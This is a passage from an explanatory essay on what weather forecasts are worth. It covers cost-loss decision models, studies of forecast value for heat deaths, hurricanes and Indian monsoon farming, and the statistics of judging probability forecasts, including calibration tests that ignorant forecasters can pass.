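The trader's cover prevents the whole loss, but most protection is only partly effective. If a cheaper cover saved only half the stock, she would need to compare its cost with the £50 it saves, rather than the £100 at risk. At £20 a day, her cost-loss ratio would be 0.4, so renting it on days with a 40% forecast would only break even.

In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) studied a form of partial protection: electricity companies bring in repair crews before a storm, which shortens power cuts but doesn't prevent them. The study used AI weather forecasts to predict power cuts in 2,491 US counties. The forecasts' value was highest at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, where it was 0.38 one day ahead and 0.30 five days ahead. Converting this into money was much harder because there was no data on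 how much time the crews save. Depending on the assumptions about time saved and the cost of lost electricity, sending crews to places chosen three days ahead instead of five was worth between $4.3 million and $217 million over the periods with the most power cuts in 2024.

Timing also complicates the basic model, which assumes one decision and a new possible loss each day. But an orchard that loses its blossom to one frost can't lose it again. People can also wait for a better forecast, though they may then have fewer options. Golkar and colleagues simulated sending crews to the 10% of counties with the highest predicted risk.

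| When the company commits | Crews it gets | Share of power cuts in the chosen counties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | All | 24% |
| 3 days ahead | All | 32% |
| 1 day ahead | All | 36% |
| 1 day ahead | 60% | 26% |

The one-day forecast is the most accurate, but committing three days ahead works better if other companies would otherwise take many of the crews. Waiting until the day before is better only if the company can still get more than about 83% of them. That threshold is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 63% to 100%.

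The model also assumes that people care only about their average costs over many decisions. This is reasonable for a supermarket chain, but less so for someone who could be ruined by one bad day. Suppose a grower has £100,000 and could lose £90,000 of it to frost, and protection costs £18,000. The cost-loss ratio is 0.2, so under the model protection is worth buying when the chance of frost is above 20%. But if each halving of the grower's money would be equally painful, protection is worth buying when the chance is above about 9%.

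Richardson extends the cost-loss model by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person. With a logarithmic utility, a grower should protect when the forecast probability is above ln(100/82) ÷ ln(100/10) = 0.086, or 8.6%. If the forecasts were always 10%, 40% or 80%, this grower would protect every day, so the forecasts would have no value, although they would save money for someone less worried about ruin.

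Finally, people may be unable or unwilling to act on a forecast. If the trader's assistant forgot to put up the cover on a random half of the days she wanted it, and she paid only when it was used, her total would rise from 15 to 24. That is less than the 33 she would lose by never using a cover, but more than the 20 she would pay to use one every day. The estimated value of a forecast therefore depends on what people would have done without it.

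Roulston and Smith modelled a public that ignores some warnings. If the share of people who respond is always the same, the best threshold for a warning is still C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If more people respond when forecasters warn only at higher probabilities, the best threshold rises. In the simplest version of this case, it is about 58% even when protection costs almost nothing, close to the 60% that Britain used for early warnings of severe weather at the time. But Roulston and Smith assumed that people respond to false alarms this way and did not measure it.

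People also have to learn how far to trust a forecast. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn from experience instead of knowing the forecast's full record. These users get less value than the standard calculation suggests, especially when their cost-loss ratio and the forecast's skill are both intermediate.

### Why a better score can mean less value

Murphy warned that a forecast can score better on one measure and still be less valuable, and the 100-day record can illustrate this. A second forecaster for the same days might say 0% on 34 days, all of them dry, and 50% on the other 66, half of them wet. Both forecasters would be perfectly calibrated. The second would have a worse Brier score, 0.165 against 0.149, but would save some users more money.

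| C/L | Cost with original forecasts | Cost with second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 29 | 33 |

Everyone with a cost-loss ratio below 0.31, including all the real users on Richardson's list, does better with the second forecaster. These users need to know when they can safely go without protection, and the second forecaster identifies 34 such days.

The original forecaster has the better Brier score because that score weights every cost-loss ratio equally. Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy with showing this in 1966. Suppose there is one user at every ratio from 0 to 1, all with the same possible loss. Together, they would save 33% as much with the original forecasts as with perfect ones, which matches the Brier skill score of 0.33. A simple average of their individual values would be about 0.22, because it gives less weight to the users with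 the most to save.

A forecast of a rare event can have a Brier skill score near zero and still greatly benefit some users. In Richardson's example, forecasts made five days ahead of more than 20 mm of rain in a day had a skill score of only 0.06, but they gave some users with low cost-loss ratios about 60% of the benefit of a perfect forecast. The score can also understate the value of a larger ensemble. In Richardson's idealized calculations, adding members beyond 30 to 50 barely improves the score, but when the event is rare, users with low cost-loss ratios can keep benefiting as the ensemble grows to several hundred members.

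Tests of real forecasts also show differences between skill and value. At about 30 Pacific stations, the average of Almeida and colleagues' ensemble predicted temperature two to four days ahead less accurately than the single forecast, yet the ensemble was more valuable for decisions about unusual heat and cold. In the study of power cuts, adding information about soil, snow and trees improved one-day-ahead forecasts by 17.5% on a standard measure of skill, but the share of power cuts that fell in the chosen counties rose by only 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.9. One reason is that the skill measure covers the ranking of every county, while the decision depends only on the top tenth. The interval still includes improvements large enough to be useful, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra information.

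The most direct test compares two forecasting systems on several decisions. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig did this for Europe in 2021, using ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen, each with 50 members. For every forecast, they averaged the cost of each possible action across the members, chose the cheapest action, and calculated what that action would have cost in the weather that followed.

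In the first of three tasks, a farmer decides whether to protect plants from frost. Unprotected plants die at or below a chosen temperature between −4 and 4°C, suffer partial damage at less than 3°C above it, and are safe at 3°C or more above it. Unnecessary protection also has a cost. The second task has the same structure but concerns protecting people from heat, with thresholds from 30 to 38°C. In the third, a wind-farm operator chooses how much power to promise and pays a penalty for delivering less. This task has 11 possible actions, rather than the yes-or-no choice in the cost-loss model.

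Raeth and Ludwig also measured decision calibration, which is how closely the costs a user expects from the forecasts match the costs that follow. The trader in the 100-day record expects to spend 15 and does. With the overconfident version of the record, she would still expect to spend 15 but would spend 20. Raeth and Ludwig call the difference between expected and actual costs the cost gap.

| Task | Standard accuracy scores | Actual costs with the AI ensemble | Its cost gap |
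|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, hardy plants, 15 days ahead | Similar | Up to 15% lower | Up to 19% smaller |
| Frost, sensitive plants, 15 days ahead | Similar | Up to 11% higher | Up to 15% larger |
| Heat, high thresholds, 10 days ahead | Similar | Up to 9% lower | Up to 18% smaller |
| Wind power, 1 day ahead | ECMWF slightly better | Slightly lower | Depends on the penalty |

Which system is better for forecasting frost therefore depends on the plants. A score such as the CRPS covers the whole range of temperatures, but a farmer with hardy plants needs accurate probabilities only around the temperature that would kill the plants. The wind-power task uses most of the range of wind speeds, which may be why the two systems differed so little on that task.

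These results are good evidence that rankings can change with the decision, but weaker evidence about which system to use. Raeth and Ludwig invented the costs because they couldn't find any real ones written out in full. The percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of settings. The forecast grid was also coarse, with points about 170 km apart from north to south. Each system was checked against a different reconstruction of the weather, which could explain some of the differences between the systems.

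The cost gap doesn't fall to zero even with perfect calibration, because Raeth and Ludwig calculate it separately for each forecast before averaging. On a day with a 10% chance of rain, the trader expects to lose 0.1 but actually loses either 0 or 1. Over the 100 days, her gaps add up to 9 although her expected and actual totals are the same. An action with a fixed cost, such as renting the cover, always has a gap of zero, even when it wastes money. Actual costs are therefore the safer basis for choosing a forecast. In the frost task, they also favor different systems for different plants.

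## What forecasts have been shown to save

The cost-loss model shows what a forecast could save someone who uses it sensibly. Measuring what forecasts save in practice is harder, because nobody can observe the same storm hitting the same town both with and without a forecast. Instead, researchers mainly compare occasions when the weather was the same but the forecasts differed, or give a forecast to some people at random and withhold it from others.

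### Deaths from heat and cold

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) took the first approach in *Fatal Errors*. They combined records of every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's forecasts of the next day's average temperature, which gave them 13.6 million county-days of data.

Suppose two July days in the same county both average 31°C, but the forecast was 31°C for one and 29°C for the other. The heat is the same, so if more people die after the forecast of 29°C, the likely reason is that people prepared for a milder day. Shrader and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a regression that holds constant the actual temperature, rainfall, the date and the county's usual death rate for that month. They added up deaths over six days so that a forecast error that only shifted a death by a day or two wouldn't count as causing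 an extra death.

The method works only if forecast errors are close to random. That is plausible, because forecasters already use the information they have, leaving only errors they can't predict. The main risk is that another weather condition, such as humidity, both kills people and makes temperature hard to forecast, but adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the regression barely changed the results.

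The table gives the extra deaths per 100,000 people for each degree of forecast error, with standard errors in brackets. On an average day, about 2.2 people in every 100,000 die.

| Forecast average temperature | Forecast too cold | Forecast too warm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 (0.006) | 0.013 (0.005) |
| 0 to 15°C | 0.007 (0.004) | 0.004 (0.004) |
| 15 to 30°C | 0.013 (0.005) | 0.002 (0.003) |
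| Above 30°C | 0.073 (0.029) | 0.002 (0.014) |

Forecasts that understate extreme heat or cold increase deaths, but exaggerated forecasts don't seem to save anyone. In very hot weather, a forecast one degree too cold adds about 3% to a normal day's deaths, while a forecast one degree too warm has no clear effect. In freezing weather, deaths rise when the forecast is too warm.

This imbalance is why more accurate forecasts save lives. In a heatwave, a forecast one degree too cold adds more deaths than a forecast one degree too warm prevents, so the errors don't cancel out over the years. Together, one error in each direction adds about 0.075 deaths per 100,000, which two correct forecasts would avoid.

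The exact split of the harm between forecasts that were too cold and too warm is less certain than the total. The main analysis groups actual temperatures into bands 5°C wide, and within a band, the days with forecasts that were too cold may have been hotter. With 1°C bands, the estimated harm from too-cold forecasts shrank and the harm from too-warm forecasts grew, while the average stayed about the same.

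Direct evidence also shows that people act on these forecasts. With the actual temperature held constant, each extra degree in a forecast average above 30°C reduced people's leisure time by about 40 minutes a day and raised household electricity use by 0.14%. Official heat warnings explain little of the effect on deaths.

Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical forecast error would save about 2,200 lives a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,000 to 3,500. Their estimate in a March 2022 draft was 1,700. Most of the lives would be saved on ordinary warm and cool days, because an average county has only about six very hot days a year. The study's main weakness is that it observed day-to-day variation in errors rather than a lasting improvement in forecasts. People might rely more on forecasts that were much better, which could make the benefit larger than estimated.

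The estimate also covers only the effect of further improving temperature forecasts that were already usually within a degree or two. It doesn't count all the lives that forecasts save compared with having none.

### Damage from hurricanes

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, used forecast errors in a similar way to study all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. They reconstructed the official wind forecasts for each county one to three days before landfall and compared them with the actual wind, federal spending and damage. The figures here are from their February 2026 revision.

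Molina and Rudik first checked whether the government acts on the forecasts. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second (108 km/h) received about $36 million more in federal money for protection, such as evacuations, temporary levees and generators, than counties with forecasts below 5 metres per second. Counties with forecasts of 20 to 25 metres per second received only about $4 million more. The spending records have no dates, so some of this "protective" money may have paid for search and rescue after the storm, although their checks suggest that this doesn't explain the result.

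About 18% of the protective spending went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 metres per second. Some of it was probably unnecessary, but under the cost-loss model a sensible user will often pay for protection that turns out not to be needed.

Molina and Rudik compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the wind forecast was 4 to 6 metres per second too low, damage was about $47 million higher per county than where it was about right. Where it was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage was more than $220 million higher, or about $5,600 per person, and federal recovery spending was $20 million higher. Errors that large are rare, making up about 1.7% of observations. Forecasts that were too high slightly reduced damage, but damage figures leave out the cost of unnecessary protection, so this doesn't make exaggeration a good policy.

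To value better forecasts, you need to include that cost, and nobody records what every household and company spends on preparing for a hurricane. Molina and Rudik get around this by assuming that people choose the amount of protection that minimizes their expected total cost. At that point, spending slightly more or less on protection makes almost no difference to the total. The value of a small improvement can therefore be calculated from damage and recovery spending alone:

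value of reducing σ by one unit = 2 × σ × β

Here σ is the standard deviation of the wind forecast's error, and β is how much costs rise for each unit of squared error. In counties with hurricane-force winds, β is about $5.5 million. At the average σ of 1.4 metres per second, reducing σ is worth 2 × 1.4 × $5.5 million, or about $15 million per county per hurricane for each metre per second. In counties with weaker winds, better forecasts had no measurable value.

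Official forecasts of hurricane strength improved by about 0.4% a year before 2007, when the US government began a programme to improve them. Afterwards they improved by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculated what later hurricanes would have cost if the slower rate had continued. They conclude that the faster improvement reduced total costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane.

I would trust the effect of forecast errors on damage more than the $2 billion.

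The dollar figure assumes that people prepare optimally, that a value estimated for small improvements also holds for the improvements accumulated over fifteen years, and that progress would have stayed slow after 2007. The figure has also changed between versions. In December 2023, Molina and Rudik gave $5 billion per hurricane for the same 19%, and another version of their abstract gives 23% and $2 billion.

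### From measured effects to national totals

Weather services often want a single number for their value to a country. Public forecasting costs more than $15 billion a year worldwide, and the US National Weather Service costs about $1 billion. Both US studies compare their results with the US budget, but the comparisons depend on assumptions that the data don't test.

Shrader and colleagues value each life at $9.5 million, so 2,200 lives a year are worth about $21 billion. But people give up time, money and pleasure to protect themselves. After allowing for this, Shrader and colleagues estimate that Americans would be willing to pay only $2.1 billion a year for forecasts with half the error. That is a gain of $3.9 billion on warm days minus losses of $1.8 billion on cool and cold days. The losses imply that people would pay to avoid better forecasts on those days, which is hard to explain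 because they are free to ignore them. The net figure therefore deserves less confidence than the count of lives.

The study also projects a net benefit of $112 billion through 2100. It compares this with a cost of $16 billion, the amount needed to spend the weather service's whole budget on better forecasts for 22 years. The projection holds the population and its habits constant and assumes a particular path for climate change. More importantly, the study didn't measure how much an extra dollar improves accuracy, so although it gives good evidence that better forecasts would save lives, its evidence about the return on a larger budget is much weaker.

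Older national estimates mostly used other methods: modelling particular decisions, adding up the value of industries that depend on the weather, or asking people what forecasts were worth to them. Different methods can give very different answers. In surveys, households in hurricane-prone areas together valued recent improvements at about $300 million a year. Molina and Rudik's estimate of $2 billion per hurricane works out at about $3.5 billion a year, since 26 of the hurricanes they studied struck between 2008 and 2022. Households may not count the public money that a better forecast saves, but a gap this large is a reason to check how a national total was calculated before quoting it.

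### A randomised trial with Indian farmers

Farmers in much of India must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will start. A late start shortens the growing season and hurts cotton more than twice as much as rice. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested whether a forecast of the start date helps. In 2022 they randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to three groups, offering farmers the forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and nothing in the other 100. The trial included about 1,240 households.

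The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. That is well beyond the two-week limit for forecasting day-to-day weather, but the method predicts only when the rainy season will begin, using climate data from the preceding months. The team told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the past 50 years. For 2022 it predicted that the rains would begin between 11 and 19 June, about the usual time, and they did.

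Before giving the forecast, the team asked each farmer to spread ten beans across periods of about two weeks to show when the monsoon might arrive. The team asked again a few weeks later. Farmers without the forecast were off by about ten days on average, and the forecast reduced this to about seven. Farmers moved their estimates part of the way towards the forecast, as you would expect from people who trusted it but also had their own experience to go on.

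What farmers did next depended on what they had expected.

| Earlier belief | What the forecast told them | Farm investment | Running a non-farm business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon (too optimistic) | The season will be worse than you think | Down 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance | Up 43%, which could be chance |
| Average monsoon | You are about right | No clear change | Not a main comparison |
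| Late monsoon (too pessimistic) | The season will be better than you think | Up 0.31 standard deviations | Down 36%, which could be chance |

The investment measure combines land, spending and whether the farmer grew cash crops such as cotton. The pessimists farmed more land and planted more cash crops. The optimists farmed less land, which can also be a benefit if it stops them from spending money they wouldn't earn back that season. Averaging over all the farmers would have hidden much of this, because the two responses partly cancel out.

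The effects on income were less clear. Pessimists harvested more but didn't make measurably higher profits, perhaps because floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, the results matched the investments much better. Among all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7% and a combined welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations, though both increases were only just statistically significant.

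The trial's biggest weakness is that it covers only one season, and the forecast for that season was right. A farmer who plants cotton because of a wrong forecast could end up worse off. If the forecast were right in 37 years out of 50 and raised food consumption by 7% each time, each wrong forecast would have to cut consumption by roughly 20% to cancel the gains. A loss that large seems unlikely for a farmer who only partly trusts the forecast, but the trial could not measure the effect of a wrong one.

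### The 2025 forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts by text message on a far larger scale. The non-profit Precision Development designed the messages and tested them with farmers before they went out in 13 states, according to its *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). The forecasts came from a blend of AI models. A team led from the University of Chicago evaluated the candidate models for the agriculture ministry, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

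That summer the monsoon began moving north as usual and then stalled. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports that the AI forecasts predicted the three-week pause. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* shows a map of a two-week dry spell next to an AI forecast that had predicted it 15 days earlier. Farmers could use such a warning to delay planting, change crops or hold off buying seed.

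This result is encouraging, but it is one success in one season, and most of the organizations reporting it helped to build or run the programme. Climatology would have missed the pause, so the forecast clearly beat it on that occasion. Measuring how often the AI forecasts predict a pause that never comes would require forecasts from many seasons and places.

The effect on farmers is even less certain. The government sent messages to 38 million people, some of whom will not have read, believed or been able to use them. The Telangana trial is the best reason to expect a benefit, but it tested a different forecast, which arrived earlier and which field staff explained in person. Even a much smaller effect per farmer could add up to a large total, and text messages cost little. The organizers plan to extend the approach to 30 countries within two years, which would be a good opportunity to measure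 the effect by sending the messages to randomly chosen areas first.

### When a good forecast isn't enough

The 2026 monsoon in India shows that a forecast can be broadly right and still not protect people from harm. *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the India Meteorological Department expected rainfall of only 90% of the long-term average, with a 60% chance of a deficient season. The warning was right for many of the places most at risk. *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable* (Shagun, 2026) found that 65 of 111 high-priority farming districts were short of rain in mid-July. By early September, nearly half of the vulnerable districts were still short of rain and farmers were losing crops, according to *With the monsoon in its final month* (Pandey, 2026).

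But the government was not ready to use the warning. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) describes how it was still rushing in June to update contingency plans that were a decade old. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) lists weak local advice and limited irrigation among the reasons small farmers struggled. Farmers can't tell from a national outlook which week to sow, and those without irrigation have few ways to protect a crop already in the ground.

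Nobody has measured how much the 2026 outlook saved, so we can't conclude that it achieved nothing. By mid-July, farmers had sown 16% less than at the same point a year earlier. Some of that drop may have been harm from the drought, and some may have been sensible caution like that of the Telangana optimists.

A forecast can also be accurate about something that doesn't help. The department's best-known monsoon forecast gives the date when the rains will reach Kerala, on India's southern tip. In 2026 the department predicted an early arrival, but the rains came late. Burlig and colleagues note that the date in Kerala is almost uncorrelated with the date elsewhere in India, so even a perfect forecast would have done very little to help a farmer in Telangana decide when to plant.

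The benefits are also unequal in the US mortality data. Better temperature forecasts would save more lives per 100,000 among white Americans than among Black Americans, although earlier research found that heat is relatively more deadly for people of color. Shrader and colleagues suggest that some groups may hear less about the forecasts, trust them less or have less freedom to change their plans. Better communication could help with the first two problems, but people who can't leave an outdoor job on a hot afternoon need other protection from the heat.

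## What a miss shows about a forecasting system

India's 2026 outlook gave a 60% chance of a deficient monsoon. If the season had turned out normal, the forecasters could have replied that they had given a 40% chance that the monsoon would not be deficient. Critics find this reply suspicious because forecasters can make it after any miss. If no outcome can contradict a 60% forecast, it seems that a probability forecast can never be wrong and so isn't worth much.

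The objection is right that a single outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0 or 100%, and even then the rain gauge could be wrong. But an outcome can be evidence against a forecast without contradicting it. A dry day is less likely if the chance of rain is 80% than if it is 33%, so it is evidence against the forecaster who said 80%, and you can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### When a run of results refutes a probability

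Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Probability statements were a problem for this view. One perpetual motion machine would refute the law of conservation of energy, but Popper accepted that, as a matter of logic, no finite run of results can refute a probability statement. Even a fair coin could come up heads a thousand times in a row, though this is extremely unlikely.

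Yet Popper also saw that physicists know when to give up a probability claim. He proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out and reject the claim if such results keep occurring. One freak result isn't enough, because the departures from the stated probability must be systematic and repeatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his general requirement that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

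Even if all the forecaster's probabilities were right, the exact sequence of wet and dry days in the 100-day record had only about one chance in 150 billion billion of occurring. Any other exact sequence would have been very improbable too, so a critic who can choose what to call improbable after seeing the results will always find something. A usable rule for judging the forecasts therefore has to name a set of results in advance, such as "12 or fewer wet days after 20 forecasts of 80%".

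Someone still has to decide how improbable a result must be before the forecasts are rejected. Popper argued that with enough observations the choice hardly matters. Suppose you reject a set of 80% rain forecasts when there would be less than a 5% chance of so few wet days if the forecasts were right. With 20 forecasts, you would reject them if 60% of the days or fewer were wet. With a much stricter cut-off of 0.1%, you would reject them only if 45% or fewer were wet. With 2,000 forecasts, the two thresholds are about 78.5% and 77.2%. Popper had in mind physics experiments involving enormous numbers of molecules, and few weather records are long enough for the choice to become unimportant.

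### The evidence in 100 days

A likelihood ratio needs no cut-off because it compares two sets of forecasts. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. On a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain, the forecaster in the record had given dry weather a 20% chance, and climatology had given it 67%. The likelihood ratio for that day is therefore 0.67 ÷ 0.20, or about 3.4 to 1 in favour of climatology.

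How much this should change your mind depends on what you thought before. If you gave odds of 10 to 1 that the forecaster's probabilities were right rather than climatology's, you should now give about 3 to 1. If you started at even odds, you should now favour climatology by 3.4 to 1.

Ratios from separate days multiply. Here is the whole record.

| Forecast and outcome | Days | One such day favours | All such days favour |
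|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, dry | 45 | Forecaster, 1.3 to 1 | Forecaster, 590,000 to 1 |
| 10%, wet | 5 | Climatology, 3.3 to 1 | Climatology, 390 to 1 |
| 40%, wet | 12 | Forecaster, 1.2 to 1 | Forecaster, 10 to 1 |
| 40%, dry | 18 | Climatology, 1.1 to 1 | Climatology, 7 to 1 |
| 80%, wet | 16 | Forecaster, 2.4 to 1 | Forecaster, 1.4 million to 1 |
| 80%, dry | 4 | Climatology, 3.4 to 1 | Climatology, 130 to 1 |
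| All | 100 | | Forecaster, 23 million to 1 |

If the days are independent, the full 100-day record, including the nine misses, favours the forecaster over climatology by about 23 million to 1. The misses alone favour climatology by about 49,000 to 1, so someone who recorded only the misses would seem to have overwhelming evidence that the forecaster was incompetent. The other 91 days favour the forecaster by more than a trillion to 1.

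The logarithmic score contains the same information. The forecaster's advantage of 0.245 bits a day adds up to about 24.5 bits over 100 days, and each bit doubles the ratio. Even a ratio this high shows only that the forecaster did better than climatology, and another forecaster might have done better than both.

### What a real failure looks like

Suppose that only 12 of the 20 days given an 80% chance of rain had been wet. If the forecasts were right and the days independent, the chance of 12 or fewer wet days would be 3%. The chance that the forecaster is right also depends on how good the forecaster seemed beforehand. The result is about 8 times as likely if the true frequency is 60% as if it is 80%, but 60% has an advantage because it was chosen afterwards to fit the result.

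This is the 80% row of the overconfident record in the discussion of calibration. In that record, it also rained on 10 of the 50 days given a 10% chance, making 18 misses in all, twice as many as in the original. The record still favours the forecaster over climatology, but only by about 3 to 1, down from 23 million to 1 in the original.

A test on 20 forecasts can fail a good forecaster or pass a bad one. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts are followed by rain only 60% of the time in the long run still has a 42% chance of getting 13 or more wet days and passing. With 100 such forecasts, a test with a similar risk of failing a good forecaster would catch this fault more than 99% of the time. If 20 perfectly calibrated forecasters take the 20-day test, there is a nearly 50% chance that at least one fails. A newspaper that looks through many forecasters for the worst one will therefore often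 find a "failure" that is only bad luck.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Public arguments about forecasts usually start after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each because they had not warned the public before an earthquake in L'Aquila that killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and several storms and financial crises to show how people judge forecasts mainly on extreme events that occurred. A forecaster judged only on those events would do best by always predicting disaster.

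You can see this by scoring the 100-day record on its 33 wet days alone. Someone who said 100% every morning would get a perfect Brier score of 0 on those days, while the forecaster would get 0.27. Over all 100 days, that person would get 0.67 and the forecaster 0.149. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, even though the average stated chance on the wet days was only 55%, which looks like a serious underestimate.

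Lerch and colleagues showed the same effect with 10,000 simulated cases. Each observation was the sum of a part a forecaster could know and a larger part nobody could know. The ideal forecaster predicted the knowable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every ideal forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
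| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster across all cases but the best on the highest observations. This is because an observation is usually that high only when the unknowable part was high too. When the observation is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, so the ideal forecast is typically further away, even though the ideal forecaster has made no mistake. The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict. If nearly everything about an event were knowable, the ideal forecaster would be the best on extreme cases too.

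It also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. One model had the best score for the current quarter over the whole period, but a simpler model narrowly beat it when they counted only the quarters with the weakest growth. When they counted only the highest inflation values, all four models looked better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a description of their ability.

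*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the problem with a shop where the strawberries sell out by midday and someone asks whether the forecast predicted it. Grouping forecasts by outcome biases the comparison, even if none are discarded. The same bias affects the finding, in the dispute about record-breaking heat, that many records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would look too cool if you checked it only when a record was set.

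Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case, including the days when nothing happened. You can still look separately at the days with a high forecast chance of a storm, because the forecaster set that chance without knowing the outcome. To give extremes more weight, you can use threshold-weighted scores like those in the tests on record-breaking weather. In the simulation, these scores put the ideal forecaster back in first place and the extremist last.

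But Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary scores at detecting which of two forecasts was right, and sometimes worse. This is partly explained by a result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. When you have to choose between two fully specified possibilities, a test based on the likelihood ratio is at least as good at detecting the second as any other test with the same risk of wrongly rejecting the first, and that ratio uses all the cases.

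### Where the evidence runs out

The calculations so far treat the days as independent, but real weather comes in spells. As an extreme example, suppose the 20 days with an 80% forecast came in five spells of four days, each entirely wet or entirely dry. There would then be 12 or fewer wet days if at least two of the five spells were dry. The chance of that is 26%, so a result that looked like a failure would be quite ordinary. The ratio of 23 million to 1 would also shrink, to about 70 to 1 if the 100 days held only as much evidence as 25 independent ones.

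Forecasting further ahead adds another kind of dependence. Even ideal forecasts made five days ahead can have related errors if they are up to four days apart, because the forecaster issues the later one before learning how the earlier one turned out. Lerch and colleagues use a standard test that allows for this to estimate how much of the difference between two average scores could be due to chance.

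Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a severe flood on a river at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%. A flood would favour the second expert by only 2 to 1, and it would take almost 300 years without a flood to favour the first by 20 to 1. Combining records from many rivers helps, but one storm can flood several of them, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Scores that emphasize extremes can mislead, because if the sample contains no event beyond the threshold, the forecaster who gave such events the lowest probability gets the best score, whether or not that probability was accurate.

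Waiting for more data doesn't help much if the climate is changing. Suppose the chance of a very hot day in some town rises steadily from 10 to 20% over forty years. A forecaster who always says 15% will look well calibrated over the whole period, although the forecasts were too high at the start and are too low now. Testing only the last ten years avoids most of this problem but leaves only a quarter of the data. The shortage of data is much worse for models that forecast years ahead.

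### Passing a test without knowing anything

There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with calibration tests. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated, whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra discovered this and review the result in *Calibration* (2011).

The method depends on choosing forecasts partly at random. An opponent who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the rule gave a chance below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if the forecaster picks the day's figure at random, the opponent can't know it in advance.

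Foster and Vohra treat this as a game between an opponent and a forecaster who tries to keep the calibration error small. A forecaster who knew the opponent's plan, including any element of chance in it, could do this by working out the probability of rain each day and rounding it to one of the permitted figures. Since every plan therefore has a good reply, the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, guarantees that a single random strategy works nearly as well against every plan, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one the opponent is using.

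A stricter calibration test would not solve the problem. An ignorant forecaster could still pass in the long run if you checked the forecasts separately on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and on any list of such subsets that a computer program could define. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) extended the result beyond calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and is very likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. Sandroni proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass such a test with the same high probability on every possible sequence of weather.

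*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives the example of a test that compares a forecaster with a fixed benchmark. The forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence of weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. An impostor picks one at random, gives it a probability of zero, and raises the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. The impostor then passes unless the chosen sequence occurs, which has a one in 1,024 chance.

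These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The forecaster knows how the test works, can choose at random and has unlimited computing power. The tester judges one forecaster at a time and rules out nothing about how the weather might behave. Dropping any of several assumptions can make honest testing possible again:

- The tester can limit the possibilities. Pomatto worked out when a theory about the process, such as a limit on how long past weather influences future weather, makes it possible to expose impostors. The best tests then compare likelihoods with those of an imaginary forecaster who starts with very little information.
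- Impostors may not be able to do the necessary calculations. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems.
- The tester can compare forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check whether each forecaster stays calibrated once you take the others' forecasts into account. A true expert always passes, and false experts fail in all but a few special cases.
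- The tester can ask for more than the published forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, note that tests immune to ignorant forecasters do exist, but they use predictions that a simple record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't contain. A weather model can supply some of these, because its developers can run it for dates and starting conditions that nobody has tried before.

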